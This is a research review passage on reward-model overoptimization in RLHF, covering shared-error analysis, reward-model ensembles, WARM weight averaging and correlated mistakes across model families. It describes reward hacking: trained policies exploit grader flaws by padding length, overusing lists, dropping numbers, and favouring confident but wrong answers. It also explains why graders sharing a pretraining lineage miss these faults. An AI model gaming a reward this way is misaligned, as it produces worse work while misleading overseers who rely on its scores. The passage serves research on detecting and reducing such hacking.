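Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimization, using GPT-4's choices between responses as a stand-in for quality. The reinforcement learning curve fit the win rates with half the error of a quadratic. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the same pattern in RLHF, direct methods and selection among samples.

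The result on policy size looks less settled. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites the work on direct methods, in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one. In a direct method, however, the policy is also its own implicit reward model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a larger policy from the effect of a larger grader.

The clearest revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a model in which responses have independent, normally distributed quality. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

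$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

A developer who lets the policy move further than about $\log M$ therefore gains little and risks overoptimization. Collecting more data also helps little, since $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For the smallest, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit barely better than $\log M$, explaining 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score compared with 99.0%. The square root's advantage was clearer for the two larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the optimum of KL-penalized training. They did not train a policy, so the rule remains untested on the gradual weight updates of reinforcement learning.

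*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies on the choices of graders that write out their judgments, and ranked the results separately for each evaluator. Readers can therefore check whether a policy's apparent improvement depends on which model measures it.

### Errors that a gold model can't reveal

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the initial policies and the gold and proxy reward models all came from the GPT-3 series of checkpoints. In most runs, the policy and the proxy differed in size, so they can't have started from the same checkpoint. In the tests of the KL penalty, both had 1.2 billion parameters, so they may have. The gold model and the larger policy both had 6 billion parameters.

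Suppose the proxy's score is $q + s + u$ and the gold score is $q + s + v$, where $q$ is true quality, $s$ is an error they share, and $u$ and $v$ are their separate errors. The gap between the scores is $u - v$, because the shared error cancels. If training pushes the policy toward responses with a large $s$, both scores rise, and the curve shows an improvement.

The proxy could acquire a shared error from related pretraining or from the gold model's labels. Because this setup treats the gold model's scores as correct, a proxy that copies the gold model's mistakes counts as accurate. In the riddle, for example, the best of 30,000 responses described a pothole as a weakness that lets water into its cavity. The proxy gave it 0.95 and the gold model gave it 0.55, so more searching had found an answer that the gold model scored higher than the correct one, "A sponge". One riddle can't establish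 how often this happens, but Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not transfer to real training because reward models' errors are substantially correlated. They also note that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores from a set of graders can't identify an error common to all of them. Adding any amount to a response's assumed quality and subtracting the same amount from every grader's error leaves the scores unchanged. Separating quality from shared error therefore requires outside evidence or an extra assumption.

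An outside measure has errors of its own. If $e$ is the grader's error and $g$ is the measure's, the apparent error is $e - g$, with variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(e-g) = \operatorname{Var}(e) + \operatorname{Var}(g) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(e,g).$$

The measure makes the grader look worse than it is when the errors are independent, and better than it is when they are strongly correlated. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures with independent errors, ideally of different kinds, such as a program that checks answers and a separate judge.

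The same problem affects an earlier test at Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies on the scores of one reward model and checked the results with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's were lower. Larger reward models were more robust.

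This test can detect errors that come from training on only one half of the data, but it is much weaker at detecting errors that both reward models got from pretraining. Bai and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive because the two models may fail in correlated ways. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) object more specifically in *Helping or Herding?* that both reward models were built on base models with the same pretraining data, so the divergence may understate how much the policy exploited its grader.

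Bai and colleagues also found an example on which their reward models generally failed. In one response to a question about US presidential elections, the assistant admits it doesn't know the answer. In the other, it claims to have searched the web and confidently gives an account with subtle mistakes, including the number of electoral votes a candidate needs. The reward models strongly preferred the second response. The researchers suspect this was because people wrote the example, while the reward models had trained only on text from models. If a policy had learned to write such answers, a second reward model with the same weakness would not have detected the errors.

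Newer experiments can reduce the problem by choosing a less closely related gold model. Aouad and colleagues used a Llama-based gold model with 70 billion parameters, while their policy and proxies were all Qwen3 models. A mistake peculiar to Qwen3 would therefore show up as a gap between proxy and gold scores, but a mistake common to Llama and Qwen would go undetected. Their policy and one of their three proxies both have 4 billion parameters and probably descend from the same pretrained checkpoint. But the proxies also differ in size, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of sharing a checkpoint with the policy.

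### How a shared bias sharpens the policy

A short calculation shows what training could do with a bias of this kind. It is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose the grader scores true quality $q$ but also favors text that the starting policy $\rho$ finds likely:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + c \log \rho(y \mid x).$$

The constant $c$ sets the strength of the bias. The optimal policy under a KL penalty is the starting policy multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. Since $e^{(c/\beta)\log\rho} = \rho^{c/\beta}$, it becomes

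$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)^{1+c/\beta}\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, which the starting policy gives 60% and 40% of the time. The quality term is the same for both, so only the power changes their odds. With $c = \beta$, the power is 2, and the new odds are $0.36$ to $0.16$, or about 69% to 31%. At $\beta = 0.1$, this shift requires the grader to score the likelier answer only 0.04 points higher.

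| Value of $c$ | Power of $\rho$ | Likelier answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\beta$ | 3 | 77% | 23% |
| $\beta$ | 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 0 | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| $-\beta/2$ | 0.5 | 55% | 45% |
| $-\beta$ | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| $-2\beta$ | −1 | 40% | 60% |

When $c = 0$, the grader has no such bias, and the policy keeps its original proportions. When $c$ is negative, the grader scores text higher if the policy assigns it lower probability. Training then makes the probabilities of the two answers more equal, or reverses their order if $c < -\beta$.

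The bias can reduce quality as well as variety. Suppose the likelier answer is slightly worse, by $0.2\beta$. Training with an unbiased grader would reduce its share from 60% to 55%, but with $c = \beta$ its share rises to 65%. In this example, quality falls once $c$ exceeds about half of $\beta$, yet the score from a gold model with the same bias still rises, because that model scores the worse answer higher.

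Increasing the KL penalty $\beta$ shrinks the effect of the bias, $c/\beta$, but it shrinks the effect of quality, $q/\beta$, in the same proportion, so it doesn't target the bias.

An unrelated grader could be biased in the same way toward text that is likely under its own base model, $\rho'$. The optimum would then be proportional to $\rho \cdot (\rho')^{c/\beta}\, e^{q/\beta}$. If $\rho'$ gives the two equally good answers 40% and 60%, the biases cancel at $c = \beta$ and the policy ends at 50% each. If $\rho'$ gives them 60% and 40%, as $\rho$ does, the result is 69% and 31%, the same as with a shared checkpoint. A different grader therefore helps only where its base model and the policy's differ in which text they make likely. Models trained on similar web text may give high probability to much of the same text.

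The illustration may not fit real reward models well. The evidence for a positive $c$ comes mainly from AI judges' preference for low-perplexity text, and the evidence about trained reward models is indirect. The log-probability of a response also falls with every added token, so a positive $c$ favors short answers, which is unrealistic because many graders favor long ones. A bias toward a high average probability per token would be closer to the perplexity results, but it wouldn't reduce to a simple power of $\rho$. If both models inherited a value bias, such as the lean toward words about agency, training could amplify it in much the same way.

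### Which errors training picks up

A policy can exploit a flaw in the grader without understanding it. This happens if, over many updates, the policy produces the flawed response at least occasionally, the grader scores it too highly, and the training algorithm makes it more likely.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out mathematically which errors get through. In the simplest version of their model, responses have nothing in common with one another, and each has a logit $z_y$, a number that determines its probability. Training changes the logit at the rate

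$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average score. Suppose the policy writes a flawed response 20% of the time, and the grader scores it half a point above average. Its logit grows at a rate of 0.1. An excellent response that scores a full point above average but appears 1% of the time grows at 0.01. The flawed response gains ground ten times as fast, even though the grader ranks it lower.

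The harm from a grading error depends on the policy as well as the grader. The most obvious harmful error is scoring a bad response above the best one. A smaller error can also do damage if the bad response is common, because the policy may start producing it consistently and take a very long time to stop. If the grader wrongly gives a response a below-average score, training usually won't reinforce that response, which does little harm unless it was one of the best. An error on a response that the starting policy almost never writes also has little effect.

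Some errors help training. In one simulation, Shang and colleagues gave the best response a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre response started out much more likely, the policy moved to it and stalled. When they wrongly gave the mediocre response −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

A similar effect appeared in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, when it was trained to follow two formatting instructions at once. When each instruction earned half credit and one was much easier for the model at the start, the model sometimes learned only the easier one. Giving credit only for following both could fix this, but in some cases half credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

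Shang and colleagues then tested whether the theory could predict which reward models work best. They trained four policies, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, on each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with a separate gold model. Ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Their adjusted version does not penalize a wrong ranking if all the inferior responses still score below the policy's average. Adjusted accuracy usually predicted the improvement better, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

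Weighting each error by the policy's probability of writing that response did not consistently help. This is only weak evidence against the idea that errors on common responses matter most, because the researchers adjusted the probabilities for length, which shrinks the large differences in probability between whole responses.

If the theory holds for language models, a grader's bias toward familiar text does more harm when the grader and policy share a checkpoint, because the grader then makes its errors on the responses the policy writes most often. An unrelated grader might make just as many errors, but more of them could be on responses the policy rarely produces.

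### When a good grader stops being good

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also define a grader's quality relative to a policy. They call a reward a proxy if its scores correlate positively with true reward on the responses of a base policy, which in RLHF is the policy after supervised fine-tuning. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy ends up with lower true reward than the base policy. This definition is stricter than that of overoptimization. On the best-of-n curve, overoptimization starts when the gold score peaks, but reward hacking starts only when the gold score falls below its starting value, at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

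Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and $k$ for the correlation,

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{k}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-k^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy has moved, and it penalizes responses that were very unlikely under the base policy much more heavily than KL divergence does. At a correlation of 0.8 and a $\chi^2$ of 4, the proxy score must rise by more than 1.2 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any improvement.

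In their RLHF experiment, a larger reward model stood in for true reward. The base policy scored 16.37 on it. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the best $\chi^2$ penalty to 16.94. The two penalties differ by less than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so the case for $\chi^2$ in RLHF rests more on the theory and on its greater consistency. The researchers did not train a policy directly on the larger reward model because they found a policy could hack it as well.

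A shared bias would make this approach look safer than it is. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, the error shared by proxy and gold also has a variance of 1, and each model has a separate error with a variance of 0.5, all independent. The proxy's correlation with the gold score is then 0.80, but its correlation with true quality is only 0.63. In the theory, the penalty's strength is proportional to $\sqrt{1-k^2}$. A developer who relied on the gold model would use 0.60 for this factor instead of the 0.77 needed, and so would let the policy move too far.

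Laidlaw and colleagues find that reward hacking usually leads to responses the base policy almost never gave, which seems to conflict with Shang and colleagues' proof that errors on such responses barely matter. Training time partly explains the difference. The proof covers a fixed amount of training, and the longer the training, the rarer a response must be at the start for the result to hold. The proof also allows responses with similar features to raise one another's probability, so reinforcing a common flaw can make a rarer and worse version of it more likely. Best-of-n can reach rare flaws without any training. A flaw that appears once in 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of appearing at least once among 1,000 samples, and the grader needs to overrate it only once to select it.

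## What do ensembles of reward models show about shared pretraining?

An ensemble combines several reward models' scores for the same response into one reward. If the members make different mistakes, a response that one member overrates should score poorly with the rest. Developers usually fine-tune all the members from one checkpoint, so mistakes that come from the checkpoint may remain in every member. Researchers can estimate how much of the error comes from pretraining by comparing these ensembles with ones whose members were pretrained separately. These experiments mostly compare reward models with one another, so they provide only indirect evidence about what a policy shares with its reward model.

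### A weak estimate of uncertainty

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, hoped to use disagreement within an ensemble to find comparisons it was likely to get wrong, so that people could label those first (active learning). They copied a small language model from DeepMind's Gopher family, gave each copy a new random final layer, and trained each on a different random half of a dataset of human comparisons of summaries.

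An ensemble can separate two kinds of uncertainty that look the same in a single model. If every member gives a summary a 50% chance of winning, the comparison is probably close, and more data won't change that. If some members give it 10% and others 90%, the uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data that more labels could fill.

In the main test, the algorithm chose 4,096 comparisons for labeling, each from 16 random candidates. Choosing the comparisons with the most disagreement did not produce more accurate reward models than choosing at random did. Two other selection strategies did no better.

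Gleave and Irving checked whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault by training one model on all the human labels and treating its predictions as the truth. They then trained new ensembles on labels sampled from that model and compared the members' disagreement with the ensemble's actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than about 13% of the variance in error.

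Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. An earlier team had reported that a similar method helped in about three-quarters of its simulated robotics and Atari tasks. Most earlier work on uncertainty had trained networks from scratch. Gleave and Irving proposed that staying close to a pretrained model reduces the number of labels needed but makes the ensemble less diverse. They didn't test this by varying the pretrained model, and they studied only summarization, where random selection may be hard to beat.

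### More favorable results with simulated labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether training on an ensemble's score reduces overoptimization. As in the design of Gao and colleagues, a larger gold reward model supplied the labels and measured the results. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, and the reward models came from Pythia models of three sizes. The 7-billion-parameter gold model came from another project, AlpacaFarm.

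Each ensemble had five reward models that trained on the same data with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the initial scoring head and the order of the data. The researchers combined the $k$ scores in three ways:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i, \qquad R_{\text{WCO}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{UWO}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

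Worst-case optimization (WCO) uses the lowest score in the ensemble. Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) penalizes disagreement by subtracting $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores from their mean. Suppose four members give a response 1 point and the fifth gives it 6. The mean is 2, the WCO score is 1, and the UWO score with $\lambda = 0.5$ is 0. A response that all five members score at 1.5 would rank lower than this one under the mean but higher under WCO and UWO.

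Coste and colleagues ran the experiment with clean labels and again with 25% of the labels flipped at random, to imitate disagreement among human labelers. In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model. Taking the mean of the ensemble's scores was the only ensemble method that led to overoptimization, and it did so only with noisy labels.

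In reinforcement learning, the two conservative methods reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient 20 times as large, which lowered performance considerably.

Disagreement among the ensemble's members helps explain these gains. The variance among the five scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean with noisy labels, but by only about 20% with the uncertainty penalty. Reward models from a single checkpoint can therefore differ in ways that a policy exploits, and an ensemble can detect those differences.

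The largest reward models, at 1.3 billion parameters, came from the same pretrained Pythia model as the policy. They have fewer parameters than the policy because a scalar head replaces the unembedding layer. With noisy labels, ensembles of these models still produced better responses than a single reward model, on 63% of prompts with uncertainty-weighted training and 74% with best-of-n. For the smallest reward models, the figures were 59% and 61%. Because the reward models also differed in size, these results don't show that ensembles help more when the policy and reward model share a checkpoint.

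*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) also used a shared initialization, starting the policy and the reward models from Meta's OPT-1.3B. Overoptimization fell both with an ensemble of three reward models and with a single network with three scoring heads, which needs fewer computing resources. The gold model was a larger OPT model, so the experiment could easily have missed an error common to the OPT family.

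Simulated labels probably make ensembles look better than they would be in practice, because their errors are random flips that don't favor any particular kind of response. Human labelers can make the same mistake repeatedly, such as rewarding copied sentences, and every member of an ensemble would learn it.

The answers to a sample prompt about the airport closest to Seattle show a limit of agreement among reward models. The policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The four answers from the conservative methods were less repetitive, and all named Seattle-Tacoma, but they placed it 10.7, 23.7, 43 and about 70 miles away. Reward models with 44 million parameters probably can't distinguish the correct distance from a wrong one, and adding more of them wouldn't help.

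### Varying the pretraining seed

Eisenstein and colleagues tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion by pretraining Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). Each run's random seed determined the model's initial weights and which part of the pretraining text it saw. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size.

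The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), writing the next reply in a conversation with an assistant (Helpfulness), and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article (XSum/NLI). The reward models for the first two tasks were trained on human comparisons, and those for XSum/NLI were trained on examples labeled by whether one text supports another.

On new examples similar to the training data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. At XL size on TL;DR, they averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged when the researchers used them to select responses or train policies. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training data do not determine how a model behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Coste and colleagues had seen a hint of this in one ensemble, where the reward model with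 the highest validation loss did not overoptimize while others with lower losses did.

The researchers had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 summaries, then had the other reward models score its choices. With XL reward models, the average score changed as follows.

| Who scored the chosen summaries | One random summary | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model that chose them | 0.67 | 2.88 |
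| Reward models from the same pretraining run | 0.67 | 2.63 |
| Reward models from other pretraining runs | 0.67 | 2.35 |

The chosen responses thus showed 89% of the apparent improvement when scored by reward models from the same pretraining run, and 76% when scored by those from other runs. Picking the highest-scoring response favors responses that the ranker overrates, and a reward model that inherited some of the same errors will overrate them too. The difference between 2.63 and 2.35 therefore roughly measures the error that comes from a particular pretraining run.

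These scores don't capture all the error that comes from pretraining. The five pretraining runs used the same architecture, training objective and body of text, so all 25 reward models could share mistakes that don't show up in the scores.

Reward models from the same pretraining run also chose the same summary more often. At base size, they agreed on the best of 64 summaries in 59% of cases, compared with 30% for reward models from different runs. At XL size, the figures were 43% and 26%. Chance agreement would be under 2%. Larger models depended less on their pretraining run by this measure, but the gap in scores did not disappear with size. During reinforcement learning on TL;DR, reward models came to agree less on how to rank responses, and those from different pretraining runs agreed less than those from the same run.

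### What the extra diversity bought

Eisenstein and colleagues then built two kinds of ensemble, each with five reward models. The members of a finetune ensemble share a pretraining run, while each member of a pretrain ensemble comes from a different one. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix a reward model's zero point for each prompt, and if the members' zero points differed, their lowest or median score would mean little. The researchers therefore added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

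A larger reward model, T5-XXL, trained on the same preference data, served as the measure of quality. The win rate is the share of prompts on which T5-XXL scored the selected response above a response from the policy before optimization. The table gives win rates for best-of-n selection by mean score, with n = 64 for TL;DR and n = 32 for Helpfulness.

| Task and reward-model size | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
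|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, base | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, large | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, XL | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, base | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, large | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, XL | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The pretrain ensemble scored highest in every comparison, but its advantage was modest. On TL;DR at XL size, varying the fine-tuning seed added 2.0 points, and varying the pretraining seed added another 2.7. On Helpfulness, varying the fine-tuning seed added more (2.6 points) than varying the pretraining seed (1.1). Model size mattered at least as much on TL;DR, where a single XL reward model did about as well as a pretrain ensemble of five Large ones.

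The benefit of separate pretraining was clearer in reinforcement learning, which moved the policy much further than best-of-n did. With large reward models on TL;DR, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 let the policy move further still. The T5-XXL score fell from 1.51 to 1.43 with a single reward model and from 1.66 to 1.56 with a finetune ensemble, but rose from 1.85 to 2.04 with a pretrain ensemble. With base reward models, the same change lowered the score in all three cases, including from −0.34 to −0.82 with the pretrain ensemble.

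These results support Gleave and Irving's suspicion that a shared pretrained model makes reward models too similar. They don't establish that this similarity caused active learning to fail, because Eisenstein and colleagues did not test active learning with separately pretrained models.

### Habits that no ensemble stopped

Even the pretrain ensembles rewarded some undesirable behaviors. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for dramatic changes in the policies during reinforcement learning and found five that ensembling did not prevent. All of these results used large reward models, and the ensembles averaged their members' scores.

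- On Helpfulness, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, about half of the policy's answers were lists.
- On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they had in common with the post. People had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying.
- On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to contradict the article, so this is an easy way to score well on consistency.

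The researchers' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but underestimate it far from those data. Optimization moves the policy into that region, where all the reward models may extrapolate the same way.

A made-up example shows why disagreement gives so little warning. Suppose five reward models trained on ordinary summaries add 0.09, 0.095, 0.10, 0.105 and 0.11 points for every ten extra words. If the policy adds 30 words, their scores rise by between 0.27 and 0.33 points. The average rises by 0.30, while the uncertainty penalty from Coste and colleagues, with $\lambda = 0.5$, increases by only about 0.0002. The worst-case score also rises, so the policy keeps adding words even if people would no longer like the extra length.

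The results for lists varied more between members. Only three of the five produced policies that wrote lists in about half of their answers, but the policy trained on the ensemble did so too. Averaging allows a few members that score lists much higher to outweigh members that score them no differently. A more conservative method might have led the policy to write fewer lists, but only if the remaining reward models penalized lists or their scores for lists differed enough. In general, the methods of combining scores performed similarly, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

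The amount of hacking the researchers detected also depended on the evaluator. T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it could have learned the same mistakes. The researchers therefore also had PaLM-2-Large, a Google language model that had not seen those data, compare responses. It judged each pair eight times in each order, and the majority decided the winner. Ensembles still beat single reward models, but win rates fell more often under PaLM-2 than under T5-XXL as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that an evaluator trained on the reward models' own data can overestimate performance.

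This conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preference data. PaLM-2-Large also differed from T5-XXL in pretraining and design, and it was prompted to choose between responses rather than score each one. T5-XXL came from the same model family as all the reward models, which could explain part of the difference.

### The policies had other starting points

None of the policies in these experiments shared a checkpoint with its reward models. For the two summarization tasks, the policy came from Google's publicly released T5-large, while the reward models came from new pretraining runs. Even the large reward models, which matched the policy in size and design, started from different random weights. For Helpfulness, the policy was PaLM-2-XXS, which belongs to a different model family from the reward models.

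PaLM-2-XXS learned to overuse lists when it was trained on scores from T5 reward models, to which it had no direct relation. A policy therefore doesn't need to share a checkpoint with its reward model to exploit it. The result can also be explained without assuming that the policy anticipated the reward model's mistakes.

The study varied only how closely the graders were related to one another, so it doesn't show whether a checkpoint shared by policy and grader would make hacking faster or more severe. The shared overrating among reward models from one pretraining run makes a similar effect between policy and grader plausible, but a policy's tendency to write a flawed response isn't the same as a reward model's tendency to overrate it. Other researchers could test for this effect by starting a policy from one of the 15 released pretrained T5 models and comparing graders from the same and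 different pretraining runs.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times the memory and computation of one. Weight averaged reward models (*WARM*; Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoid this by averaging the models' weights into a single network. The method depends on the same shared pretraining that limits ordinary ensembles.

The procedure starts with one pretrained language model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning. The developer trains $M$ reward models from it, varying the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate. If $\phi_i$ stands for all the weights of reward model $i$, the final grader has the weights

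$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i.$$

Averaging the weights of two arbitrary networks would usually produce nonsense, because two networks can do the same calculation with their units in different orders, and averaging would then mix unrelated units. Fine-tuning from a common pretrained model keeps the weights close enough to avoid this. Ramé and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two such reward models produced a model at least as accurate as the two were on average. This property, called linear mode connectivity, doesn't hold for networks trained from scratch, even from the same random weights. WARM therefore couldn't simply average reward models from Eisenstein and colleagues' separate pretraining runs.

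Ramé and colleagues also explain mathematically how averaging weights differs from averaging scores. In their simplified model, a run learns to use feature $j$ of a response with probability $p_j$. The feature affects the score only if the network both detects it and gives it weight in the scoring layer. With many runs, the influence of each feature is proportional to

$$p_j \ \text{ when averaging scores}, \qquad p_j^2 \ \text{ when averaging weights}.$$

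The square arises because WARM averages the detecting and scoring parts separately, then multiplies the two averages. If 20% of runs pick up a misleading cue, the cue keeps 20% of its influence in an ordinary ensemble but only 4% in WARM. A cue that every run picks up keeps its full influence in both.

WARM therefore suppresses mistakes specific to individual runs, such as fitting a mislabeled example. When the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels, WARM fit the wrong labels less closely than an ordinary ensemble did. It was also more accurate, by less than a percentage point, on summaries unlike the training data. But if all the runs inherit a bias from their common checkpoint, $p_j$ is close to 1 and WARM preserves the bias. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for biases in the preference data, noting that if each reward model relies mainly on summary length, WARM probably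 will too.

In reinforcement learning, a policy trained with WARM, which averaged the weights of six reward models, beat one trained on the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. Averaging ten delayed the collapse in quality further but did not raise peak quality. WARM also did better than an ordinary ensemble when both used two reward models. Cost kept the researchers from training policies on larger ordinary ensembles, so it's unclear how WARM would compare with a diverse ensemble of five or ten.

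The evaluators in this experiment were not fully independent. The 79.4% figure comes from the judgments of PaLM-L, a large Google model that had also labeled the reward models' training data. A second evaluator, pretrained separately from the reward models, also detected hacking. But it and the policy were both PaLM-XS models, so they may have started from the same pretrained checkpoint and shared blind spots.

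WARM loses the diversity that comes from combining different architectures and pretraining runs. It also produces only one score, so a developer can't penalize disagreement between reward models. Starting the reward models from different points in the same supervised fine-tuning run recovered a little diversity, but they all still shared their pretraining.

### Ensembles from several model families

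Much of the later work has tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need, often by sharing more weights between members. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several designs, including one that attaches several scoring heads to a single network. It cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles, whose members also differ in the network's internal layers, resisted hacking better than ensembles whose members differ only in their heads. This fits the T5 experiments, where ensembles with more varied members were more robust.

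*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembling mitigates reward hacking and derives how quickly the benefit grows with the number of reward models. The proof assumes that the reward models are independent draws from one distribution, and gives different training runs as an example. Runs from a single checkpoint can satisfy this assumption and still share a bias. Adding more of them brings the ensemble closer to the average score of such runs, which may not be close to the true reward.

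*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a test with AI judges from four families. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved mathematics problems and also served as one of its own judges. The other judges were Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo, each from a different developer. The reward was the average log-probability that the judges assigned to "Yes" when evaluating a solution.

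The policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, improved at first but fell with longer training, while the ensemble's reward kept rising. This decline is stronger evidence of hacking than a fall in a gold model's score, because GSM8K has known answers and measuring accuracy on it doesn't depend on another model's judgment. Using judges from four families did not prevent the decline.

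The result doesn't establish that all four judges had the same weakness. Averaging log-probabilities penalizes a firm rejection heavily, so three judges at 90% and one at 1% give a lower reward than four at 50%. But the policy can still gain by moving one strict judge from 1% to 10%, even though that judge would still reject the solution. Part of the rise in reward may also have come from the policy grading its own solutions more leniently, since its judgments could change during training while the three outside judges stayed frozen. Repeating the run with only the outside judges, and tracking each one's score separately, would show how much of the hacking depended on the policy grading its own work.

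## Do graders from different families make independent mistakes?

An ensemble of graders helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes, so a developer might choose graders from different companies. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often models from different families make the same mistakes, and found much more overlap than chance would produce. Most of these studies compare models with each other, as graders or as test-takers. A few compare a judge with a separate model whose answers it grades, which is closer to how a grader relates to a policy.

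### Agreement on wrong answers

Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two models gave the same wrong answer. They used public results for 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard.

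On HELM, when both models in a pair answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would produce 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so two unrelated models could both choose the same one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline by comparing each pair with how often the other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. This isolates what a particular pair has in common, but it also includes mistakes that all models make in the baseline, and a mixed ensemble can't catch those mistakes.

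Kim and colleagues used a regression to find which pairs of models agree most often when both are wrong. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6. Two models can share an architecture without sharing a checkpoint, so the architecture result doesn't isolate the effect of lineage. On HELM, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. The coefficients imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of the questions they both miss, compared with about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate.

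Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure, called CAPA, uses the probabilities each model assigns to the answer options:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

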